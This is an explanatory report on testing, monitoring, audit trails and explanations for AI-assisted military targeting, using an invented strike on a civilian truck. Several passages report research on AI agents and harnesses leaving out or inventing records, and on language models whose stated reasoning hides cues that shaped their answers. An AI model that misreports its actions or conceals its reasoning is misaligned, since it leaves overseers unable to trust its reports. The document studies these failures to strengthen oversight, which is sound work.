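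The best military evidence here comes from radar. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025), funded by the French defence ministry, trained models to recognise ten vehicle types using only simulated images, then tested them on real ones. Accuracy was 80.6% with one simulator, 86.4% with another and 87.9% with both. The 3D vehicle models and the learning method were the same, so the simulators caused the gap of nearly six points between the first two results, even though people found it hard to tell the simulated images from real ones by eye. With both simulators, the models still labelled 20.4% of T-72 tank images as T-62s. The experiment concerned training data, but the same differences would distort a test that used simulated images.

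Synthetic images have clearer benefits as a supplement to real data. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites several studies in which adding them to scarce real images improved military detectors. Mixed methods also look promising for testing. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that mixed-reality tests, which combine a physical vehicle with virtual elements, reproduced real failures better than pure simulation.

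A programme seeking credit for simulated trials should run some scenarios both in simulation and in reality, and count how often the verdicts differ. The zero-failure rule applies here too, so after 59 independent matched runs without a disagreement, the verdicts could still differ in up to 5% of cases. The test manual permits an independent test set made entirely of synthetic images, which would have no built-in check against real ones. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the department provide common, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own.

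### What changes after fielding

Test results start to go out of date once a unit begins using the system. Performance can drift because the unit takes on a new mission, the enemy adapts or the world changes. For example, a detector tested in summer may later have to work in snow, or recognize trucks that now carry camouflage nets.

The system changes too, and when a contractor retrains a model, the new version can make different mistakes even if its average accuracy is the same or better. Patel and Jung took an alert threshold set for a detector trained on nuScenes and applied it to one trained on KITTI. One of their uncertainty measures separated right from wrong detections better on KITTI, with an AUROC of 0.905 against 0.749. Yet the old threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes, because the uncertainty values were generally lower. The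 datasets also differed in sensor and location, so the new detector was not the only cause, but engineers still need to reset the alert threshold whenever they change the model.

Compression is an easily overlooked change, and recall measured on the full model in a laboratory does not show what recall the compressed model will have on a drone. A drone has much less computing power than a server, so engineers may store the model's numbers less precisely (quantisation), remove some of its connections (pruning) or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) studied driving companies whose engineers described rerunning simulation tests after such steps. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that simulations can miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended processors.

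### Monitoring when nobody knows the truth

Staff in the field can monitor a system without knowing whether a given alert was right. They can compare the brightness, range and terrain of recent images with those in the test data. They can also track the number of alerts per hour, the spread of confidence scores, disagreements between sensors and the share of alerts that analysts reject. For this, the system has to record its inputs and outputs. No single mission requires such records, so designers must plan for them early.

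These signals can show that something has changed, but they don't measure error. When Patel and Jung's detector went from clear weather to rain, its typical uncertainty values moved by at most 0.03, while the share of its accepted detections that were wrong nearly doubled. An alarm based on typical values would probably not have gone off. Analysts' rejection rates are also a weak guide, since a tired analyst who approves everything produces the same low rate as a perfect detector.

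A force learns the truth about a target late, if at all, and only for an unrepresentative sample of targets. It is more likely to learn about the places it struck than about those it ignored. If it counts every strike without a known error as a success, its error rate will look lower the less it investigates.

Missed targets are the hardest errors to find. The hypothetical detector left 98,906 objects unflagged, and five of those were valid targets. An analyst who checked 1,000 of the unflagged objects at random would have about a 95% chance of finding none of the five. A unit can better estimate the miss rate by planting known cases, for example by driving its own vehicles through the sensor's view and counting how many the detector finds. This works only for targets the unit can imitate well.

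### When to retest, and when to go back

| Event | Why earlier results may not apply | Useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed model | Errors may move to different objects | Withheld test set on the field hardware, with a new threshold and a case-by-case comparison with the old version |
| New sensor or sensor settings | The images differ from those in the test | Live trials with the new sensor |
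| New region, season or enemy tactic | Conditions fall outside the operating envelope | Trials in those conditions before relying on the system there |
| New task, such as moving from video search to targeting | The base rate and the cost of each error change | New validation, with precision at the new base rate |
| Unexplained shift in monitored signals | The cause is unknown | A random sample labelled by people, then tests aimed at the likely cause |

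A retest schedule tied only to version numbers will miss some of these events. It also fails for AI agents that keep a memory. Richard and colleagues note that these agents' behaviour can change as the memory grows, even if the software stays the same. They suggest defining the conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

Reverting to an earlier version is safest when an update introduced the fault and nothing else has changed. The earlier version must still work with the current sensors, and its test results must cover the current conditions. If the contractor updated the model because of drift, reverting brings back the original problem. It may then be better to switch the function off and have analysts do the work, if there are still enough of them and they are in practice.

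Reverting to an earlier version also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already produced. Targets it produced may be on an approved list, so staff must find them and review them again. Richard and colleagues warn that restoring an agent's saved state discards what it has acquired since, and that corrections may not reach copies of the wrong information held by other agents.

### Field early or test for longer?

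Slow testing can also lead to deaths. Soldiers may die because they lack a detector that would have found the launcher firing at them, and a force that is still testing a tool for spotting civilians near a target will carry out strikes without it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that 79 major US weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. GAO recommended bringing in testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and seeking users' feedback throughout. Engineers can also use images from early use to improve the next version, because they show real conditions that no test range can reproduce.

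GAO argues for earlier and more frequent testing. It called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because the problems it reveals often come from unrealistic plans made years earlier. In November 2025 the defence secretary ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight. Better infrastructure could allow more trials per month, but weaker oversight makes it easier to field a system without those trials, and the people living near its targets would bear much of the risk.

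Frequent updates can also keep a team from collecting enough results. A team that flies 30 sorties a month and gets the equivalent of 275 trials from them needs about 11 months of failure-free results to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the contractor replaces the model every month, the team will never have enough results for any one version, unless it can show that results for one version carry over to the next. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a briefing on the department's guidebook, says that keeping fielded systems working will require monitoring and regression testing. Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests to catch anything an update has broken, so it adds no new cases.

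Staged fielding is a reasonable compromise. A unit can first run the detector alongside its analysts without using its output for targeting, and then use it only in conditions that the tests cover. Richard and colleagues describe fielding such systems as a continuing decision, which commanders would revisit as evidence arrives or expires. That decision then includes how often to update the system. Releasing a version every quarter instead of every month would triple the trials behind each one, and three months of trials without a failure would lower the upper bound on its failure rate from about 1.1% to 0.4%.

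## What must an audit trail record?

Monitoring and investigating a strike that went wrong both depend on records. The US Department of Defense's test manual does not require a log of each operational decision, so armed forces largely have to decide for themselves what to record.

A log is a list of events that software writes as it runs, with entries such as "14:09 nomination approved". An audit trail links these entries and makes any changes to them detectable, so that someone who wasn't there can reconstruct a decision. *Brain API* (2026) compared a full decision record with the ordinary log of a checker that admits or rejects requests from AI agents. An auditor could answer all six test questions from the full record but only two from the log, which contained nothing about the alternatives. The full record's perfect score means little because its designers chose the questions, but the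 log's gaps are real. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reviewed eight existing log formats and found none that recorded a decision's context, its logic, links between systems and human overrides together.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes an audit, an independent examination, from auditability, a property of the system's design and the processes around it. A force can own an auditable system that nobody audits, or order an audit and find that the software never recorded the necessary facts, when it is too late to add them.

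### One nomination, field by field

The table gives an invented record for the strike on the family's pickup.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and their age | Drone clip from 14:02, seven minutes before the analyst's approval | Could the truck have moved, or another have taken its place? |
| Database entries | "Farm track used for launches", last confirmed 11 months earlier | Did old intelligence make the truck look more suspicious? |
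| Model and configuration | Detector 4.2, installed the previous day; alert threshold 0.70 | Had anyone tested this version at this threshold? |
| Prompt or query | "Launchers within 20 km" | Did the search leave out other explanations? |
| Output and confidence | "Rocket launcher" 0.83; "civilian truck" 0.12 | Did the model make the mistake, or did a later step? |
| Operator's screen | Yellow box, "HIGH", third of 41; no image age | Could the analyst have seen the reasons for doubt? |
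| Warnings | "Location entry over 180 days old", dismissed after one second | Did the software raise the problem, and what did the analyst do about it? |
| Time spent | Eight seconds | Did the analyst have time to look properly? |
| Human decision and author | Analyst A approved the nomination at 14:09; Commander B approved the strike at 14:16 | Who approved what? |
| Later assessment | "Launcher destroyed"; changed nine days later to "civilian vehicle" | Does this case count as an error in the system's statistics? |

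An audit trail must record the model's output and what the analyst's screen showed in separate fields. The detector gave "civilian truck" a score of 0.12, but the screen showed only "HIGH". An investigator who had only the model's output might blame the analyst for ignoring an alternative that the analyst never saw.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) proposes a similar list of technical details to record for scientific software, including the exact input, the preprocessing and the rule that turned an output into an action. A targeting record also needs fields about the people involved. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) asks teams to identify what sources an operator has besides the AI's advice, and where those sources come from, to judge how much influence the AI may have. In the truck example, this means recording whether the analyst opened anything besides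 the alert.

A record of review times could settle some public disputes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reporting that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military called the figures in that reporting "baseless in fact", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. But review time is only a rough measure of attention. An analyst may need only eight seconds to assess a launcher parked in the open, or may leave an alert on screen for three minutes while talking to someone else.

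An approval must also identify exactly what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record covering that recipient and attachment. In targeting, an approval of "target 3" could attach to a different truck if the order of the list changes. The approval should include the location, the time and a reference to the image. The Cove suggests a spoken version, in which the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identifier and any flag about the data's origin, and the commander acknowledges each one. Its scenario gives the commander 90 seconds to decide, so even this spoken exchange would take up a noticeable share of the time.

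Brandes argues in *Record Sufficiency* (2026) that a record should also state what a decision does not establish and what must stay true for it to hold. On a target list, "approved" could mean "approved as a launcher at this place, while no civilians are nearby". A commander who sees only the word "approved" may assume that it covers more than this.

Brandes also tested which defects an automatic check of a record's format can catch. He made 164 versions of three synthetic records, each version with one defect. The check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all blank. A buyer who confirms that a targeting system has all ten fields therefore still has to check that they contain something useful.

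Language models and agents need a longer record because they may take many steps before producing a plan. Richard and colleagues treat the whole sequence, including the agent's use of tools and memory, as the thing to test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log each tool call and its result, rejected plans, and the influence of retrieved information. The reasons an agent records may still be false.

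### Provenance across linked systems

The truck's nomination passed through a drone's ground station, a detector, fusion software, an intelligence database and a ranking tool. Even if each keeps a good log, investigators may be unable to tell which entries concern the same truck. Provenance is the recorded history of where an item came from and what happened to it. A common standard, W3C PROV, describes it using entities (such as the clip or the nomination), activities (such as detection or ranking) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In practice, the ground station gives the clip an identifier, and every later system keeps a link to the items it used.

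Investigators can then trace a strike back to the original clip. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes how auditors could use such links to find the evidence behind a claim, the model version that drafted it and the person who approved it. Staff can also trace forwards from an error. If the farm-track entry is wrong, they can find every nomination that relied on it. They can also find any targets that a faulty model update put on an approved list.

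Provenance can also expose false corroboration. If the nomination cites a drone detection and an intelligence report whose author relied on that same detection, it has only one independent source.

These links are most likely to break where one organisation's system feeds another's. In the scenario from The Cove, an ally supplies the model and the intelligence, and the commander has never met the analysts. When a link is missing, investigators should not assume either that a violation occurred or that somebody gave approval. In one of Zhao's examples, an email's log entry has no identifier to match it with other logs, and the firm has lost the server log that might have contained the approval. He classes the claim that someone approved the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

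### What hash chains and timestamps prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, contents of entry *n*)

If someone later changes the analyst's recorded time from eight seconds to eighty, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to the next entry, and repairing that link breaks the one after it, and so on to the end of the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a log, in which a checker can also spot gaps in the numbering.

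Someone who controls the whole log can still change a record and recompute every hash. To guard against this, the unit can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, which is called anchoring. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, a timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time. The authority never sees the record, so this can work for classified material. The signature proves that the record existed by that time and lets investigators detect later changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only existence and integrity for such methods, and notes that people must still trust the operator when the log is in the operator's own domain.

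None of this proves that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the record kept by a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and records its actions. They made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28. Similarly, if the ground station's clock is an hour slow, a hash chain will preserve the wrong time.

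A second record, kept outside the harness's control, worked much better. Dai and colleagues had their test environment keep its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, then compared it with the harness's record. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. In a separate test, a panel of people who had only the harness's record flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. The ledger also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, a fault nobody had planted. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

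These agents were fixing software, and armed forces do not appear to have published a comparable test for targeting. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that in civilian practice, vehicle regulations and standards already require end-to-end traceability for car software, but AI agents in drones and robots face no equivalent requirement.

A military counterpart to the ledger could be the record that an aircraft or launcher makes when it releases a weapon. If a force claims that a named officer approved every strike, then under Zhao's proofs, a single confirmed release with no matching entry in a complete approval log would refute the claim. Supporting the claim is harder because investigators would need independent evidence covering every release. And if the force mistakes a wooden decoy for a launcher and both systems accurately record that identification,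 the records will agree but be wrong about the target.

### When can a decision be replayed?

"Replay" can mean displaying the recorded outputs again or running the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does the first, storing every response from the model and its tools and replaying them from the log. Investigators can use this to follow what happened, but not to learn whether the model would produce the same output again. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, describes re-running a prompt a month later as "a new experiment" and does not guarantee exact reruns of models hosted elsewhere, because these can change.

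A detector is easier to rerun than a language model. Engineers need the original frame, the preprocessing steps, the model, the threshold, and matching software and hardware. For a language model, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the model and tokenizer versions (a tokenizer splits text into pieces), the serving software, the numerical precision, the cache and how the server groups requests.

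The grouping matters because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the same prompt, with the same settings and random seed, can give different text depending on what else the server is processing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this variation to the order of arithmetic, which can change with the batch. Computers round as they go, so the order affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it starts from the left, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. In a language model, such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and everything after that word may then differ.

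Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one small model, with an overhead of about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%. A force could reserve this slower mode for requests that feed into targeting.

Database updates are a separate obstacle. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that rerunning an agent against changed data answers a different question from rerunning it against the original data. If someone corrected the farm-track entry after the strike, a rerun might not nominate the truck, making the system look better than it was. The audit trail should keep a copy of each entry the system retrieved, or the database should keep its old versions. The trail should also preserve the agent's memory as it was at the time. *Springdrift*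 (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's complete state at intervals so that engineers can restore an earlier one.

When engineers cannot rerun a request exactly, they can run it 100 times under the closest conditions they can recreate. If the system nominates the truck 97 times, the error was typical for that input. If it does so three times, the original output may have been rare, or the conditions may have differed in a way nobody recorded. But even a perfect replay would not show that the process was sound. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs hold enough to repeat a decision but not enough to judge whether the model was fit for its purpose or had the right data.

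### Limits of logging in the field

Suppose a drone records video at 5 megabits per second. An hour of video takes up 2.25 gigabytes and would take 50 hours to send over a poor radio link of 100 kilobits per second. A 10-kilobyte text record would take less than a second. The unit could send the text and a hash of the video immediately and upload the video after landing. If the enemy shoots down the drone first, investigators can use the hash to authenticate a surviving copy of the video, but not to rebuild it.

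Anchoring also needs a working communications link. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which covers AI-controlled robots, explains that the time between anchors determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. If a unit anchors its log every ten minutes, someone could remove up to ten minutes of records this way. The paper suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk uses, but a unit under jamming or radio silence cannot do this.

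Thirty 20-hour sorties by this drone would produce about 1.35 terabytes of video. A headquarters can store that easily, but a vehicle with many feeds may have to delete some of it. Deleting everything except the strikes would leave the force with no footage of the alerts its analysts rejected or the scenes in which the detector found nothing. It needs both to estimate error rates, and a random sample of each would take little space.

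Retention periods create a similar problem, because an inquiry may begin years after a strike. aiAuthZ erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so investigators can still verify the chain. They could establish that a decision was made and what its outcome was, but they could not examine the video or rerun the model. Records of strikes therefore need to be kept longer than routine ones.

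An enemy who captures a log could learn where a force has been looking, which sources it trusts and what its detector misses. If the log includes the alert threshold, the enemy can test disguises against it. A device can limit this risk by encrypting each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it, while headquarters holds the separate decryption key. This protects entries only after the device has encrypted them, and a central archive that holds both the records and the decryption keys would be a more valuable target than any one device.

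Forces can also hide individual details. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that replaces sensitive details with hashes, so the owner can later reveal a detail and prove it is the original. The software should add a random number to something like an officer's name before hashing it. Otherwise, an enemy with a list of officers could hash every name and look for a match.

### Does logging shift blame to operators?

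Analysts may suspect that the record exists mainly to blame them. A record of clicks alone would show who approved the truck in eight seconds, but not which officer required 60 reviews an hour.

Some evidence supports the worry about defensive behaviour. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Record-keeping had changed their organisation, said 58 respondents, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people altering large amounts of information to meet performance targets and changing it back after the audit. The respondents were civilians with software experience, mostly early in their careers. Soldiers whose records could end up in a criminal case may have stronger reasons to evade record-keeping.

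Analysts in a targeting cell could respond to logging by leaving alerts open longer to look careful, or by rejecting every doubtful one. Rejecting doubtful alerts would spare some civilians but also let some real launchers fire. Commanders should therefore watch for sudden changes in review times and rejection rates when logging begins.

Without a record, however, blame can still fall on the last person to approve the target, who has no evidence of what the screen showed. The truck's record partly helps the analyst, because the screen hid the age of the image and the civilian alternative, and engineers had changed the model the day before. The dismissed warning counts against the analyst, but much less if the software had shown 300 similar warnings that shift. The record should therefore include workload, the number of warnings and the names of the people who approved the update, chose the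 threshold and set the pace. This fits UK Ministry of Defence policy, which states that the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares such records with the forms that surgeons and pilots sign, and claims that signing does not slow these professions down. The comparison is weak for an analyst who has eight seconds per target. The paper is more convincing when it argues that a record makes people answerable, but that accountability also requires that something can change as a result, such as the design of the screen or the required pace.

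Software can capture most of the fields automatically, including the screen, the timing and the model version, but only the analyst can supply the reason for dismissing a warning. If analysts expect punishment for entering "no time to check", they will enter something else, and their commanders will not learn that the pace is too high.

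## Can an explanation show why the system named a target?

The audit trail for the strike on the family's pickup would show that the detector scored the truck 0.83 as a rocket launcher, but not what in the image produced that score. Software makers offer explanations for such outputs. Some come from the model's own calculations, so engineers can check them. Others are text from a language model and may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. In recent experiments, some well-known methods failed simple tests of whether their explanations reflected how the model reached its output. People who saw explanations usually accepted more correct advice, but seldom got better at rejecting wrong advice.

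### What the explanations consist of

The table gives an invented example of each kind for the pickup and shows which are instrumented (generated from the system's recorded state).

| Kind | Example | Instrumented? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A bright patch over the roof | Yes, if it comes from the model's own activations |
| Feature attribution | "Detector alert 45 points, farm-track entry 25" | Yes, if engineers rerun the real system to get it |
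| Nearest training examples | The five training photos that the model encodes most like this one | Yes, but only as a record of similarity, not of cause |
| Counterfactual | "Without the ladder, the score falls to 0.41" | Yes, because anyone can rerun the altered image |
| Links to source evidence | The drone clip and the database entry | Yes, if the software logs what it used; no, if a language model adds the links afterwards |
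| Calibrated confidence | "83%" | Yes, but it gives no reason |
| Stated reasoning | "The shape and location fit a launcher" | No, because the text does not record the calculation behind it |

Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017, shows how engineers compute a heat map. An image model converts a photo into a coarse grid with many channels, each of which responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the "rocket launcher" score would rise if each channel became slightly stronger, and averages this over the grid to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the photo. With *A*ₖ for channel *k* and *w*ₖ for its weight,

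map = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ).

The grid limits how much detail the map can show. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an object must cover about four grid cells, or 8% of the picture on a 7-by-7 grid, before such a map can locate it reliably. In the paper's brain scans, pituitary tumours covered about 0.9 of a cell on average, and Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour only 1.3% of the time. Adding a finer grid to the paper's own method raised its hit rate on these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%, so it still missed most of them. A truck in drone video may be just as small, and the ladder on its roof is even smaller.

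Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs, often using Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a ranking tool gives the truck 80 points out of 100. It would give 50 points with only the detector's alert, 30 with only the farm-track entry, and 10 with neither. The alert adds 40 points on its own and 50 on top of the entry, so its share is the average, 45. The entry's share is 25, and the two shares make up the 70 points above the baseline. The calculation shows how much the entry raised the score, but not that the entry was 11 months old or wrong.

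To rerun a complex model fewer times, some tools fit a simpler surrogate model to its outputs and explain the surrogate instead. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, cautions that surrogates are approximations and may capture only part of what happens inside the original model.

Confidence scores are easier to check, because engineers can compare them with results. If a detector is well calibrated, about 83% of the alerts that it scores at 0.83 are correct. But this holds only if targets are as common in the field as they were in the calibration data. Suppose one object in ten was a valid target in that data, but only one in 1,000 is in the field. The odds that an object is a target fall from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 111, and the odds that an alert is correct fall by the same factor. Even if trucks and launchers looked the same in both places, only about 4% of alerts scored at 0.83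 would be correct, so showing an analyst "83%" would be worse than showing no number.

### Testing a heat map

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. During those years, researchers found that a plausible heat map could be wrong. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the "sanity checks" Adebayo and colleagues introduced, which showed that some maps barely respond to changes in the model. Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels, retrained the models and found that several methods ranked pixels hardly better than chance.

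Today's deletion test follows the same logic without the retraining:

1. Run the detector on an image and record the score.
2. Blank out or blur the most highlighted pixels, a few per cent at a time, and rerun the detector after each step.
3. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the score collapsed early, so the highlighted pixels mattered.
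4. Repeat the process with pixels chosen at random.

The comparison with random pixels is essential. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), one model's area was 0.221 with its heat map and 0.480 with random pixels, so the map marked much of what the model relied on. Another model's heat map was no better than chance, with an area of 0.544 compared with 0.508 for random pixels.

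Testers can still get misleading results. Blurring a patch creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. A weak detection also produces a small area under the score curve because its score starts low. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares conditions using only detections with similar scores. Without that control, testers might conclude that heat maps become more faithful at night when only the detector's scores have fallen.

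The randomisation test changes the model instead of the image. Engineers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redraw the map. A model with a scrambled final layer can no longer classify anything, so the map should look very different. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the test on 60 brain scans. The old and new maps had a correlation of 0.330 for Grad-CAM, but 0.920 for LayerCAM and 1.000 for Eigen-CAM. The last two methods were mostly tracing structures in the scan, regardless of what the model had learned.

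Testers need the results of both tests because a heat map can do well on one and badly on the other. LayerCAM's deletion score on the brain scans was 0.49, close to Grad-CAM's 0.47. The results can differ because a map that traces a prominent object will cover pixels the model needs, even if the map hardly depends on the model.

They should also not judge a heat map by whether it covers the target. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect that their classifier recognised some tumours partly by changes in the surrounding tissue. A faithful map would highlight that tissue and score poorly for missing the tumour. In targeting, a map that kept highlighting the ground beside the truck might help engineers discover that the detector had learned to recognise farm tracks. They can look for such patterns across thousands of test images before anyone uses the detector in the field.

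An enemy may be able to interfere with the explanation as well as the detection. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two studies in which changes too small for people to notice altered the heat maps.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Text explanations need a different test, in which testers plant a false cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer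 in an earlier conversation. A list of a targeting assistant's own past nominations could easily contain a similar cue.

These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same cases differently gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for the model DeepSeek-R1, whereas an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young thinks his more explicit hints explain part of the difference.

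Which text people see also matters. A keyword search of Young's data found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Users often cannot read the trace. OpenAI, for instance, shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

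A targeting assistant would get much of its information from reports and databases instead of the user's question, and stated reasoning is less reliable for information from those sources. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models cues about what a person would like to hear and checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For every model, it did so less often when the cue came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Raw material, such as an email chain, led to fewer such statements than a plain summary did. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and user message by at most 7 points. The cues concerned politics, ethics and expertise, so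 the rates for intelligence reports may differ, but testers could use the same method by planting a false report in a database.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a falsehood, because a person or a model can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. Mentioning the hint also doesn't prove that it changed the answer. But if the old farm-track entry moved the truck up the list, a commander needs to know that, and an accurate explanation that leaves it out is little help.

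Engineers can test which retrieved reports affected the ranking of targets by removing each report in turn, rerunning the request several times and recording how the ranking changes. This gives them an explanation based on measurements even when the model's own account is incomplete. The test requires many runs, and it can miss the influence of two reports that contain the same information, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

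### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even a faithful explanation is useful to an analyst only if it leads to better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), a team that includes US Army researchers, tested this with 320 members of the public. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. All of them saw an AI prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made no detectable difference to participants' accuracy (p = 0.44), but they led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

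*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. If analysts behaved like these participants when reviewing the hypothetical detector's 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, explanations would lead them to approve four or five more true alerts and 23 more false ones.

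*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared types of explanation. High-school graduates saw AI answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants mostly could not check them for themselves. The acceptance rates below are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
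|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points, but of wrong answers by only 2. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong ones. But with 25 people per group, all the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

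There is also evidence that explanations can help a lot. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Language-model explanations raised their accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, and people overcame 47.5% of wrong AI predictions, up from 27.5%. When they saw the model's probabilities instead, their accuracy was 47.0%.

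The result was most likely better because an LSAT question contains what a reader needs to check an argument, while Palod's participants had no way to check. This fits research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), in which explanations increased reliance but links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. An analyst can't check the sentence "the shape and location fit a launcher" on its own, but a link to the drone clip lets them look at the pickup's roof.

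Expertise may not protect people from misplaced trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), trained medical scorers rated their trust in an AI system at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without. They trusted the explained system slightly more than their own manual scoring, which the study interpreted as a sign of misplaced trust. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an older experiment in which 41 people saw the same wrong AI decisions, but one group also saw a misleading explanation. That group was 9.8 times as likely to trust the AI.

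### Automation bias among future officers

Few experiments have measured automation bias in soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomised whether the advice was correct.

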